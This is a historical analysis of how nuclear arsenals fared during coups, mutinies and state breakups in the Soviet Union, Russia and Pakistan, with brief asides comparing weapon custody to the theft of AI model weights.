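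Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, who review the case studies in Sokolski and Tertrais, note that nobody has established whether the weapons on the bombers had coded locks, so no one can say what a successful raid would have given the attackers. They add that the government seems to have had no plan for an uprising in Azerbaijan, so it improvised an evacuation that put the weapons on a runway in front of a crowd.

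### Emptying the republics

Whatever happened at the airfield frightened Moscow. During 1990, and probably into early 1991, the military withdrew its tactical nuclear weapons from most of the republics in almost complete secrecy. Sokov believes that by the spring of 1991 they remained only in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the four republics that also had long-range strategic weapons. Most of the withdrawn weapons went to central storage sites, which were better guarded and more strongly fortified than the depots of ordinary units. The withdrawal was probably the most useful precaution of these years, because it meant that when the Soviet Union broke up, eleven of the fifteen new states had no nuclear weapons whose control could be disputed.

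The withdrawals left the storage sites in disorder. Crews took weapons to whichever site was nearest or had space, so some sites held more warheads than the rules allowed, and their staff had trouble keeping conditions inside stable. These problems took about fifteen years to fix. Officers also told interviewers that record-keeping was often poor. Sokov is inconsistent about when the record-keeping problems began. In one passage he blames the withdrawals of 1990 as well as the later ones, and in another he says that accounting still worked reasonably well until 1992.

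The later date fits better with what happened next. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council, said that a commission he had set up could find only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices. The commission's head, Vladimir Denisov, explained that it had found the devices that were already in Russia by 1991 but not those due to arrive in 1992. Lebed's numbers changed from one telling to the next, and he later withdrew the claim, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2004 Denisov announced that the commission had matched the records to the weapons.

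Sokov accepts this, and suspects that crews had put warheads in the first available depot without updating the records. But he thinks nobody had tried to check the records against the weapons before Lebed ordered it in 1996. If so, for about four years the Russian government could not have said with confidence whether any of these devices was missing.

### Gorbachev loses his briefcase

On 18 August 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. A group of his most senior officials, including the vice president, the defense minister and the head of the KGB security service, wanted to prevent a new treaty between the republics. They sent a delegation to press him to resign, and cut off his communications just before it arrived.

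Three officers were on duty with his Cheget, or launch briefcase, in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his own. Prosecutors later published the officers' testimony, which Tsypkin (2004) translated in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*. At 4:32 p.m. every line and the television went dead. General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters, told the senior officer that this was as it should be, that it would last 24 hours, and that the president knew. When the officer asked a KGB general what was going on, the general told him it was none of his business.

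The next morning the relief crew arrived knowing nothing about the coup. A border guard colonel refused to let them in but lent them a transistor radio, from which they learned that Gorbachev was supposedly too ill to govern. In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff unit responsible for the briefcases, received a report that a rock slide had cut the cable. By then he too had heard the news on the radio, and he understood that the rock slide was a cover story. That evening the crew flew to Moscow with the briefcase, its memory erased.

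Gorbachev got his nuclear briefcase back after the August 1991 coup collapsed. Sokov estimates that he was cut off for 73 hours, while Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* puts it at 76. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* says the connection was restored in the early hours of 22 August, which would make it more than 79. By any of these figures, the president could not authorize or forbid a launch for at least three days. According to Sokov, cutting him off required only three people to collude: the head of the KGB, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.

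### Could the plotters have launched?

The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, had the other two briefcases, and both supported the coup. The day after it failed, *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the plotters were believed to have had all the launch codes. *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* (Kramer, 1991) says the West worried that the plotters might launch nuclear weapons and that weapons might be seized in ethnic unrest. On 2 September, the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev in Moscow about control of the weapons and was not reassured (National Security Archive, 2021).

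Experts disagree about whether the plotters could have launched, partly because much about the command system is secret. Sokov thinks the other two briefcases gained the full powers of the president's briefcase once it was out of contact. That would have let the plotters raise the alert level and, if the early-warning system reported an attack, order retaliation. He does not know whether they could have launched without such a warning, but Pauly and Sagan think it plausible. They rely on the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote that the Soviet leader could order a first strike, provided the General Staff turned his permission into a command.

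Tsypkin considers it practically impossible for one faction to have seized control of the strategic weapons. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Operators in Moscow then deactivated the two remaining briefcases, and nobody seems to have given one to the vice president, Gennady Yanaev, who was drunk throughout the coup. Well-informed sources also say that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed among themselves to stop the plotters from sending orders to the strategic forces. Moiseev told an Italian newspaper that he had made all three briefcases useless by changing the codes. Sokov does not believe his account, and Moiseev had good reason to claim credit once the coup had failed.

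Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor whose investigation produced Boldyrev's testimony, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. The Moscow Times reports that when Boldyrev learned of the broken connection, he asked somebody to look into it and went home as usual. Stepankov took this to mean that the president's briefcase had never been essential, and that the top generals of the army and the KGB controlled the weapons.

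The two readings are easier to reconcile if the briefcases mattered less than the plotters or the newspapers assumed. The briefcases convey only permission to launch, while the General Staff holds the launch codes. Tsypkin himself cites a senior Soviet official who said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president. The important question is therefore whether a General Staff under Moiseev could have bypassed the three hostile commanders and sent a launch order.

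Sokov says it could have, because it had already bypassed them to raise the alert level on the morning of 19 August. A former submarine commander recalled that the Northern Fleet put all its strategic submarines on alert that day, ready to fire even from the pier. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the far east, wrote that crews had nuclear bombs loaded on their aircraft and received envelopes with arming codes and targets. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup, so Sokov takes the story as proof that the plotters did not need him. The evidence is weak, because the story comes from a blog post published twenty years later. Even if it is accurate, getting an air base to load bombs for a few hours is much easier than getting its crews to drop them.

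The commanders' pact had gaps as well. It did not cover the short-range weapons of the ground forces, whose commander was Varennikov. The defense ministry's 12th Main Directorate had custody of all the warheads, but nobody has reported which side it took. The head of the rocket forces brought his mobile missiles back to their garrisons, and Tertrais records two explanations: he wanted to reassure Washington, or he wanted the crews where he could watch them.

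The plotters probably could not have launched nuclear weapons with the briefcases alone, but a General Staff united behind them might have been able to. The General Staff was not united, and there is no sign that the plotters wanted to launch anything. The three commanders and others doubted that the coup would succeed. Documents from the National Security Archive show that key army units disobeyed orders and sided with the resistance. If the coup had seemed likely to succeed, the same officers might have obeyed its leaders. Tertrais's point about Reggan, that winning was the surest way to gain control of the weapons, also applies here.

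Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, dealt with the part of the problem that had affected Gorbachev personally by moving the leaders' bodyguards, and then their communications, from the KGB to separate agencies. As far as anyone outside knows, they did not change the nuclear command system.

### Four states and one arsenal

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Gorbachev handed his nuclear briefcase to Yeltsin. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had nuclear weapons on their territory. The four countries belonged to the Commonwealth of Independent States, a new and very loose association that put the strategic weapons under a joint command led by Shaposhnikov. Yeltsin was supposed to consult the other three leaders over a special telephone before launching anything. According to the Belarusian leader, they used it once, to test it. The three leaders had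 no technical means to stop Yeltsin from launching.

Shaposhnikov's command answered to four heads of state on nuclear matters, so in practice it answered to nobody. Sokov describes how quickly it began to pursue its own political aims. In January 1992 a conference of officers demanded that all the Commonwealth's leaders appear before it, and only two came. The next month a spokesman for the officers said that the military would act on its own if the leaders ignored its demands. In the first quarter of 1992 the armed forces spent 60 to 65 percent more than the Russian parliament had budgeted.

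Even the whereabouts of the briefcases were uncertain. In 1992 Time reported that Western intelligence had lost track of one of the three after the coup and had only just traced it to the defense ministry. Sokov writes that officials who reported only to Yeltsin had all three by March 1992. But Tertrais, in the same volume, writes that Russia's defense minister abruptly took one from Shaposhnikov in July 1993. If Tertrais is right, an officer of the Commonwealth still had a launch briefcase more than a year after the date by which Sokov says Russia had them all.

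### Ukraine's custody without codes

Ukraine was the hardest case. In October 1991 its parliament declared that the country would be free of nuclear weapons and that those on its territory were there temporarily, but it also demanded a say in preventing their use. That autumn a center attached to Ukraine's new military staff studied whether the country could take over the weapons and use them to deter Russia.

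The study concluded that Ukraine should not pursue its own bomb. The strategic missiles had such a long minimum range that they could not hit anything closer than the Urals, including Moscow. Taking control of them looked feasible, and experts in Russia's rocket forces thought Ukraine could do it in nine months. But Ukraine would also have had to maintain the warheads and eventually build new ones, which it could not afford.

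Ukraine took over much of the arsenal, mostly through oaths of loyalty. In February 1992 about half the officers of a heavy bomber division at Uzin swore allegiance to Ukraine. Their commander said he had refused an order that month to move the bombers to Russia. On 23 February President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the removal of tactical weapons to Russia but kept the decision quiet for more than two weeks. On 5 April he placed all strategic forces in Ukraine under the administrative command of his defense minister, and by the end of the month the officers of the remaining strategic units had also sworn the oath. In May the staff of two warhead stores at air bases did the same.

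At that point Ukraine had custody of some warheads, and Sokov calls it a de facto nuclear state, but it did not control their use. Moscow still held the codes for arming the weapons, and the 12th Main Directorate had removed the targeting data from the warheads of the air-launched cruise missiles before the staff changed sides. There were persistent rumors that Ukrainian engineers were trying to get around the codes, but they had no quick way to do it, which gave diplomats time to negotiate. A stolen AI model would ordinarily have no such codes to delay its new owners.

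Some accounts attribute Ukraine's change of course to a clerical error. Soldiers in the joint forces were supposed to swear loyalty to the Commonwealth. Shaposhnikov told those in Russia to swear loyalty to Russia, and his cable also went to Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. Tertrais writes that this led Kyiv to block the withdrawal of tactical weapons and seek access to the launch controls. Feaver treats it as a clear example of a trivial mistake with large consequences.

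Sokov's chapter, on which both draw, supports a weaker claim. His source for the cable dates from January 1992, whereas Tertrais puts the episode in the spring of 1991, before the Commonwealth existed. Sokov suggests only that Kravchuk's decree of 5 April "could have been" a response to the cable. Kyiv gave a different reason for stopping the withdrawal of tactical weapons in February, which was that Russia had not let it monitor their destruction. Moscow suspected that Ukraine was testing how others would react if it kept them. The Ukrainian study of a nuclear deterrent also came before the cable. The mistake probably made things worse, but Ukraine was already interested in the weapons.

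The other two states, Belarus and Kazakhstan, were less ambitious. Belarus began to ask for compensation and security guarantees. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, hoped to keep Soviet missiles in his country as part of a Russian base. He got Yeltsin to sign a statement to that effect in a private meeting. Yeltsin did not tell his staff, who learned of the statement when Washington complained. Moscow then withdrew it.

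All three eventually gave up the weapons. Ukraine let the withdrawal of tactical weapons resume under a March 1992 agreement with Russia, and it was complete by May. Because neither side trusted the other, their representatives checked every warhead's serial number against the logs in Moscow, so this part of the withdrawal was better documented than the parts carried out on friendlier terms. Removing the strategic warheads took until about the mid-1990s. Sokov gives much of the credit to the United States, which insisted that only Russia could inherit the Soviet Union's nuclear status and had money to offer. He doubts that outsiders would have as much influence over the next breakup.

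### Moscow, October 1993

In the autumn of 1993, a constitutional dispute between Yeltsin and the Russian parliament turned into open fighting in Moscow. Armed supporters of the parliament attacked the General Staff building, which houses the nuclear command center. An attack there could be more serious than the theft of a nuclear briefcase.

Very little is known about the attack on the headquarters. Tertrais mentions it in one sentence in Sokolski and Tertrais, citing *War Scare*, a 1999 book by Peter Pry. He does not specify how many people attacked, whether they got inside or whether they were interested in the command center. Sokov's chapter does not mention the attack. 19FortyFive states that Yeltsin kept control of the arsenal throughout the crisis. Both accounts can be true, since the attackers may have chosen the headquarters simply because the army's leaders worked there. The fighting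 clearly counts as acute turmoil, but whether it was also a nuclear close call depends on details that nobody has published.

When Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, the head of his security service, Alexander Korzhakov, illegally took his briefcase and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power." Nobody used force, so this report does not count the incident as turmoil. But the danger came from Yeltsin's own bodyguards, whom he had taken away from the KGB so that the people protecting him could not cut him off.

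### The Wagner mutiny of June 2023

Wagner was a private army, financed by the Russian state, that fought in Ukraine under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. In June 2023 the defense ministry ordered its fighters to sign contracts with the regular army, and Prigozhin refused. On the evening of 23 June his tanks crossed from occupied Ukraine into Russia, and by dawn they were in Rostov-on-Don. Other columns drove toward Moscow. They shot down a command plane and six helicopters and stopped about 200 kilometers from the capital, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). The president of Belarus announced a deal on the evening of 24 June, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

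On 24 June, during the mutiny, Euromaidan Press' *Wagner coup prepares to seize nuclear weapons depots* (2023) reported a rumor that Wagner planned to seize nuclear depots in the Voronezh region. The rumor came from Atesh, an underground group of Ukrainians and Crimean Tatars, which said it had heard of the plan from an agent inside Wagner. Atesh was at war with the Russian state and had an interest in making it look weak.

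The best investigation is Reuters' *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt* (2023), which used videos and interviews with residents to follow a group of Wagner vehicles. The group left the main column near Pavlovsk and turned east, in the direction of Voronezh-45, one of Russia's twelve national storage sites for nuclear weapons. It fought Russian forces at the first village, then drove about 90 kilometers unopposed, passing through the middle of a town with a military air base. By Saturday evening at least 75 vehicles had reached Talovaya, 100 to 110 kilometers from the storage site. A helicopter fired at them there, and the fighters shot it down, killing both crew members. Reuters could not establish where the group went next.

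Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's military intelligence chief, told Reuters that some of the fighters reached the site itself. He said they wanted small, backpack-sized Soviet nuclear devices and that only the store's locked doors kept them out. He offered no evidence, and the page Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published under his name only repeats the interview. An unnamed source close to the Kremlin partly supported his account, saying Wagner had entered "a zone of special interest" and alarmed the Americans.

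A White House spokesman said that the American government could not corroborate the report and had seen no indication at any point that nuclear weapons or materials were at risk. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the claim "a new piece of fake news", according to TASS's *Kremlin rejects Kiev’s claim Wagner fighters reached nuclear base during mutiny*. Peskov would have denied it even if it were true. The American statement is stronger evidence. US satellites might have missed a few trucks at the gate, but Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists thinks they would probably have noticed anyone moving weapons out of the site.

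Residents of Talovaya are the closest thing to neutral witnesses. One told Reuters that, as far as he knew, the column went no farther and drove back the way it had come the next day. The Moscow Times (2023) cites a resident who said the fighters stayed in the town until Sunday. A smaller party could have gone ahead, but nobody has produced a video, a photograph or a named witness to show it. Reuters also found a crater in another road leading toward Voronezh-45, which suggests that the Russian military may have wanted to block that route. In November Ramberg still wrote only that the mercenaries "allegedly approached" the site. A year after the mutiny, ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin* noted that people were still debating what Prigozhin had wanted.

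It is also doubtful that Voronezh-45 has any working backpack nuclear weapons. US government reports from 2020 to 2023 list nuclear mines in Russia's active stockpile, but the Federation of American Scientists says that stockpile includes warheads waiting to be taken apart, and the mines may be among them. Kristensen doubts that there are any at Voronezh-45. Amy Woolf, who advised the US Congress on nuclear weapons for decades, told Reuters that any surviving ones would almost certainly not work.

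On this evidence, a well-armed mutinous column got to about 100 kilometers from a nuclear storage site, and no closer. Matt Korda, also of the Federation of American Scientists, called it "virtually impossible" for a group outside the state to break through Russian nuclear security. The weapons are stored without some of their parts, and anyone trying to use one would need help from the 12th Main Directorate to complete and unlock it.

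That argument is strong as long as the directorate's staff stay loyal. Wagner got as far as it did largely because other soldiers did not resist. A Russian security source told Reuters that two military formations had orders to fight the mutineers and did nothing. Until President Putin denounced Prigozhin on television at ten in the morning, others reportedly assumed that Wagner was acting on the Kremlin's orders. Some officers sympathized with Prigozhin. There is no evidence that anyone guarding the warheads did, but in 1992 the staff of two Soviet warhead stores changed sides without a shot being fired.

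## Did Pakistan's coups and power struggles endanger its weapons?

The staff of those two Soviet warhead stores had to choose between governments. As far as is publicly known, Pakistan's nuclear guards have never faced that choice, because the army has stayed together in each of the country's coups. Feroz Khan, who wrote the chapter on Pakistan in Sokolski and Tertrais, thinks this is why the weapons stayed safe. Rulers changed, sometimes violently, but the army and its chief kept the program going, and he finds no "terrifying moment" when the country might have lost control. In November 1993 Khan joined the army directorate that coordinated nuclear affairs, and he later served in its successor. He knows things that outsiders don't, but he also has reason to think well of the people he worked with.

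### The coups before the bomb

Tertrais lists three Pakistani coups, in 1958, 1977 and 1999. Pakistan had nuclear weapons only during the last. In 1958 its atomic energy commission was two years old. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the minister who soon took charge of the commission, later called it "no more than a signboard". By the July 1977 coup, Bhutto was prime minister and had started a weapons program, but it was still years from producing a weapon.

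The 1977 coup shows how a secret program can change hands. Prime Minister Bhutto had kept the generals out of nuclear decisions. The army supplied engineers, barracks and old ammunition depots without learning the technical details. After overthrowing Bhutto, General Zia-ul-Haq moved coordination of the program from the prime minister's office to his own chief of staff's, but kept the leading scientists and civil servants, including Ghulam Ishaq Khan. Bhutto feared that Zia would trade the program away for conventional arms or foreign aid, but Zia did not.

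Zia worried about disloyal insiders and looked for them crudely. He suspected that many of the commission's scientists were secretly Ahmadis, members of a religious minority, and the program sidelined anyone under suspicion until investigators cleared them. Feroz Khan calls this bigoted and says it served as the personnel screening of its day.

### The plane crash of August 1988

By 1988 Pakistan had enough fissile material to assemble a few devices at short notice. Zia was both president and army chief, and he made the nuclear decisions himself. On 17 August his plane crashed, killing him, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff and several other senior officers. Zia had dismissed the prime minister and parliament in May, so no elected government was in place to take over.

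Under the constitution, the presidency passed to the chairman of the Senate, Ishaq Khan. General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army's vice chief, had taken a different plane. He became army chief and chose not to declare martial law. Nuclear authority went from Zia to Ishaq Khan, and Beg coordinated the program on his behalf.

Benazir Bhutto, the daughter of the man Zia had overthrown and hanged, won the election that November. Before she took office, Beg set four conditions, including that she support Ishaq Khan for president. Tertrais writes that Ishaq Khan kept the program's secret files instead of passing them to her. She later said that he and the army had kept her in the dark. Beg denied it, and told Feroz Khan that the two leading scientists had briefed her in full. Her complaint is easier to believe because in June 1989 she accepted a briefing on Pakistan's own program from the director of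 the CIA. By accepting it, she lost whatever trust Beg and Ishaq Khan had in her.

Feroz Khan's own evidence suggests that, contrary to his conclusion, the military did not have an organizational system in place in 1988 to prevent a loss of control. In *Pakistan*, an earlier draft of the chapter, Khan (2012) writes that Beg was "not privy to the details" of the program while he was vice chief. Beg's predecessor had known them only because he had also been Zia's chief of staff. Beg, the most senior surviving general, therefore knew little about the program he now had to help run, and continuity depended on one elderly civilian who had not been on the plane.

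Zia's death does not count as acute turmoil, because nobody is known to have tried to seize power. It was still a bad moment for a state that had concentrated its nuclear knowledge in so few people.

### The files go to army headquarters

In April 1993 Ishaq Khan dismissed Benazir Bhutto's successor, Nawaz Sharif. The Supreme Court put Sharif back in office, and their dispute nearly halted the government for weeks. In July the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, pressed both men to resign. The interim prime minister was a former World Bank vice president who had been living in Washington. Ishaq Khan did not trust the interim government with the nuclear program, so he gave Waheed responsibility for the program and all the documents. Major General Ziauddin took charge of them at army headquarters.

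The army as an institution, rather than a general who was also president, became the program's custodian only in 1993, and even then its control was incomplete. The scientists could take matters to the president, the prime minister or the army chief, and the army had no legal power to interfere. A. Q. Khan, who ran the uranium enrichment laboratory, exploited this to sell nuclear technology abroad.

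### The coup of October 1999

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That October Sharif, who was prime minister again, forced out the army chief and appointed General Pervez Musharraf. In December the Strategic Plans Division, a new body under Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, replaced the army's nuclear directorate. Musharraf then proposed a National Command Authority to make decisions about the weapons. Sharif accepted the idea in principle in April 1999 but asked his foreign minister to examine it, because he was wary of giving the military a bigger role.

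On 12 October Sharif tried to dismiss Musharraf as well, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka. Sharif named Ziauddin, the general who had taken charge of the nuclear files in 1993, to replace him. The army's senior commanders refused to accept Ziauddin, and troops arrested Sharif within hours.

Before the coup, according to an Islamabad newspaper, the prime minister had the final authority to order a launch. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999), Todd Sechser called this authority "merely symbolic", because Pakistan had no coded locks to stop officers from using weapons without it. After the coup, Musharraf had both the legal authority and control of the army. Kidwai stayed in his post, and the same organization looked after the weapons throughout.

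This episode is the best case for Feroz Khan's argument, but it also came closer to testing that argument than he acknowledges. For a few hours, two generals had a claim to be army chief, and one of them knew the nuclear program well. If even a few commanders had sided with Ziauddin, the guards at nuclear sites might have received orders from both generals.

### The National Command Authority and the Strategic Plans Division

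Musharraf's government formally announced the National Command Authority in February 2000. Feroz Khan describes three tiers:

- **The authority itself** decides by consensus, through two committees. The first, made up of senior ministers and the military chiefs, decides on the use of the weapons. The second brings the military chiefs together with the heads of the scientific organizations, and oversees the development of new weapons.
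- **The Strategic Plans Division** is the secretariat. It brought the laboratories under control, which nobody had managed in the 1990s, and by 2012 it had a security force of about 20,000 troops.
- **The strategic forces commands** of the army, navy and air force train and administer the units that would fire the weapons. They do not have operational control, which remains with the authority.

The president chaired the authority under Musharraf, and the prime minister chairs it now. Tertrais writes that few people doubt the military would have the final say, whoever chairs it.

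### From Musharraf's emergency to the riots of 2023

Musharraf's hold on power began to weaken in March 2007, when he fired the chief justice and lawyers protested in the streets. In July troops stormed a radical mosque in Islamabad, and a wave of suicide bombings followed. On 3 November he declared a state of emergency and suspended the constitution. He gave up his army post later that month but remained president, and on 13 December he issued an ordinance that gave the National Command Authority a legal basis, with himself as chairman. Two weeks later an assassin killed Benazir Bhutto as she left an election rally in Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters.

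Benazir Bhutto's death did not change who controlled the weapons, because she held no office. Musharraf kept nuclear authority until he resigned under threat of impeachment in August 2008. That authority then passed to Bhutto's widower, Asif Ali Zardari, who became president and later voluntarily gave the chairmanship of the National Command Authority to the prime minister. Parliament endorsed the system in 2010. Kidwai ran the Strategic Plans Division throughout, so Feroz Khan's description of the handover to civilians as smooth is fair.

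It is less clear whether these months count as acute turmoil. Musharraf already held power, so the emergency was not a seizure of power in the ordinary sense. The better reason to count them is that militants took over the Swat valley, in the northwest, and the state lost its authority there.

Parliament removed Imran Khan as prime minister in April 2022 by a vote of no confidence. His successor, Shehbaz Sharif, took over as chairman of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear weapons. Nobody used force, so this was an ordinary political crisis. The riots of 9 May 2023 were more serious. After the authorities arrested Khan, his supporters broke through the gate of army headquarters and burned the residence of the army's commander in Lahore. Sharif remained chairman, and there is no public sign that anyone tried to reach a nuclear site. But the army later dismissed a lieutenant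 general and two other officers for failing to protect its property. It isn't publicly known whether they sympathized with the crowd or misjudged it.

### The new chain of command

In November 2025 the 27th Amendment to Pakistan's constitution abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which had been separate from the three services, and created two new posts. The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also became Chief of Defence Forces, and a Commander of the National Strategic Command was to oversee the nuclear forces.

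Under the Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), the prime minister fills the second post, that of commander, from among the army's generals, on the army chief's recommendation, for a renewable three-year term. No court may review the choice, and the usual rules on retiring or removing a general do not apply during the term. The commander reports through the army's chain of command, according to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA.

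Some commentators thought civilians had lost their place altogether. The Week's *There is now only one power czar in Pakistan* (2025) predicted that the National Command Authority's work would become the new defence chief's "sole mandate". The bill that the National Assembly passed on 20 August 2026 during an opposition walkout (The Express Tribune, *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026*, 2026) does not go that far. Nukta reports that it gives the defence chief the old chairman's seat on the authority, and had described the cabinet's version as keeping the prime minister as head of the authority.

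In practice, power has still shifted toward Munir. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) predicted that he would have full command of the Strategic Plans Division and primacy over the navy and air force chiefs, who had been his equals. A prime minister who disagreed with him about the weapons would have little support among the officers involved in the decision.

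The changeover also left an eight-month gap. The joint chiefs' chairmanship ended on 27 November 2025, but the first nuclear commander, General Aamer Raza, took office only on 27 July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office* (2026). In the meantime the law on nuclear command still referred to the abolished post of chairman, which is presumably why the August bill is backdated to November. Nothing is known to have gone wrong in those months. But Feroz Khan's case for continuity rests partly on long-serving insiders, and Kidwai had been in charge for more than fourteen years when Khan's chapter appeared. Raza is not such an insider, since he has served in neither the Strategic Plans Division nor the army's strategic forces command, according to an opinion article in The Quint.

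### The 1995 plot and the problem of insiders

Pauly and Sagan agree with Feroz Khan that weapons are safer when their security does not depend on who wins the latest political fight, but they have doubts about the army itself.

In 1995 the army arrested a group of officers for plotting a coup under Major General Zahirul Islam Abbasi, who allegedly had links to Islamist groups. Pauly and Sagan put the number of officers at 40, while The News International's *Army had foiled conspiracies against PPP regimes twice* reports 36 officers and 20 civilians, and says that the head of military intelligence tipped off the army. At the time, MEED also mentioned reports that the officers had tried to smuggle weapons to guerrillas in Indian-held Kashmir. Both accounts could be true, but if only the smuggling account is, there was no coup plot.

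If there was a plot, the army caught it before anyone acted, as Feroz Khan would expect. But Abbasi was director-general of infantry at army headquarters, where the nuclear files had been since 1993. There is no evidence that he had access to the files or wanted it. Still, Ishaq Khan had moved them there because he considered the army the safest institution in the country, and two years later a senior officer at that headquarters was under arrest. Feroz Khan, who was working on the nuclear program at the time, does not mention the plot in his chapter.

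Pauly and Sagan worry about what would happen if such a group succeeded. If all authority rests with the army chief, and officers with radical beliefs take over that post, nobody else can check them. The changes of 2025 make this objection stronger than when they wrote it.

Pauly and Sagan also doubt that Pakistan can screen its guards reliably. Insiders took part in two attempts to kill Musharraf in 2003. In January 2011 a bodyguard of the governor of Punjab murdered him for opposing the blasphemy law, and that June the army arrested a brigadier on suspicion of ties to extremists. Pauly and Sagan admit they have no evidence about the Strategic Plans Division's own staff.

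The relevance of these cases to nuclear weapons depends on what an insider might steal. One man with a rifle can kill a governor, but he would need several accomplices and a vehicle to steal a warhead from a guarded store. One person with the right access might be able to steal documents or a copy of an AI model alone.

### Weapons on the road

The conflict between "always" and "never" is sharpest when a state scatters its weapons in a crisis. The enemy can no longer find them all, but each one has fewer guards and more people nearby who could steal it. Pauly and Sagan call this the vulnerability/invulnerability paradox.

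In Pakistan, this could compound the insider problem. If a militant group attacked India, India mobilized, and Pakistan dispersed its weapons in response, the weapons would be most exposed just when the militants were most active and some officers might sympathize with the militants.

After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other along the border for ten months. Feroz Khan says that the Strategic Plans Division dispersed Pakistan's nuclear assets into silos and made them "impenetrable", although Pakistan's command authority permitted no nuclear deployments. He presents this as a success for the new command system, and as far as anyone knows, it was. But he mainly describes hiding the weapons from India, and he gives no details of how the division protected them from thieves while moving them.

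Pakistan reportedly relies heavily on secrecy to protect its nuclear arsenal. Two American journalists wrote in 2011 that it moved nuclear materials in unmarked civilian vans with very little protection. France did something similar at Reggan, when it sent the guarded convoy out empty and moved the nuclear part in a Citroën. Pauly and Sagan place the van story at one extreme of the public debate and, at the other, a senior Pakistani weapons official's 2012 claim that he could leave a nuclear weapon on the road for ten months and nobody would be able to detonate it. Feaver takes the van story more seriously, as a reminder that the lack of known accidents in Pakistan may only reflect a lack of information.

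Short-range weapons add to the danger because they are useful only near the front, and their commanders may need advance permission to fire in case communications fail. Pakistan and India fought again in May 2025, and it is not publicly known whether Pakistan moved any warheads.

### What if the army split?

Dispersing the weapons would be most dangerous if the army were divided at the time. No Pakistani coup has tested this. Sechser pointed out in 1999 that coup leaders rarely have the uniform military support Musharraf had, and he expected that rival factions would normally fight over the arsenal.

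The Pakistani army has also split at times. In March 1971 Bengali units in East Pakistan mutinied and joined the war for Bangladesh's independence. After Pakistan lost that war, a group of officers told the military ruler, General Yahya Khan, to hand over power to Bhutto or face a coup (Naya Daur 2020). Some of the same officers later plotted against Bhutto. All this happened before Pakistan had a bomb, but it shows that the army can split over ethnicity, defeat and politics.

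If two generals each claimed to be army chief today, the outcome would depend largely on which one the officers of the Strategic Plans Division's troops obeyed. Those officers would have to choose, perhaps separately at each site.

The reforms of 2025 make it clearer who is in charge in normal times, which might have helped at Reggan, where the base commander answered to two headquarters that ended up on opposite sides. But a faction that captured the army chief's post would now face fewer people with the standing to refuse its orders. The heads of the Soviet navy and air force could agree to resist the plotters in August 1991 partly because they led services of their own. Their Pakistani counterparts now rank below the army chief, and the nuclear commander is an army general appointed on the chief's recommendation. In October 1999 the dispute over the chief's post lasted only a few hours,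 because the senior commanders all took the same side.

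## How accurate were fears about North Korean successions and other predicted collapses?

A base rate for turmoil in nuclear-armed states has to include quiet years as well as crises like those in France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. North Korea has had many years in which experts expected a crisis and none came. Specialists have predicted the end of the Kim family's rule since at least 1990. Predictions made before the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, were not about a nuclear-armed state, but the later ones relied on much the same reasoning.

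### Forecasts before the 2006 test

In June 1990 the American political economist Nicholas Eberstadt published an opinion article called "The Coming Collapse of North Korea". Two years later Aidan Foster-Carter, a British analyst, wrote a book-length report arguing that the system would not outlive its founder, Kim Il Sung, and that his successors would have to negotiate a merger with South Korea. Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, and his son Kim Jong Il took over smoothly. In 38 North's *Obama Comes Out as an NK Collapsist* (2015), Foster-Carter quotes his own forecast and admits that it has embarrassed him for more than 20 years.

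In a 2004 article for the Hoover Institution, Eberstadt estimates that famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans, and perhaps a million, between 1995 and 1998. Forecasts now began to include deadlines. On 11 December 1996 John Deutch, the outgoing director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that North Korea would go to war with the South, collapse or move toward reunification. Raddatz (1996), in *Deutch*, reported for NPR that Deutch expected one of the three within three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Future of North Korea May Become Clinton’s Biggest Foreign Policy Test* called the prediction startlingly frank. Foster-Carter recalls that the newspaper's Jim Mann noticed at the time that Deutch had left out the possibility that nothing would change, which is what happened.

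Wendy Sherman, who worked on North Korea for President Clinton, recalled a meeting at the start of his second term at which everyone expected a collapse within two years, according to a Cato Institute article. Late in 1997, the CIA convened a panel of former officials, academics, and military and intelligence officers. Its report, CIA's *Exploring the Implications of Alternative North Korean Endgames* (1998), records guesses from two to ten years. Most of the panel doubted that the country could continue as it was for more than five. Wampler (2006), in *North Korea's Collapse?*, writes that the panel concluded collapse was likely within five years. This slightly overstates the report, which calls the timing uncertain and says it isn't meant as a prediction. Even the longest guess, ten years, ran out in 2007 without a collapse.

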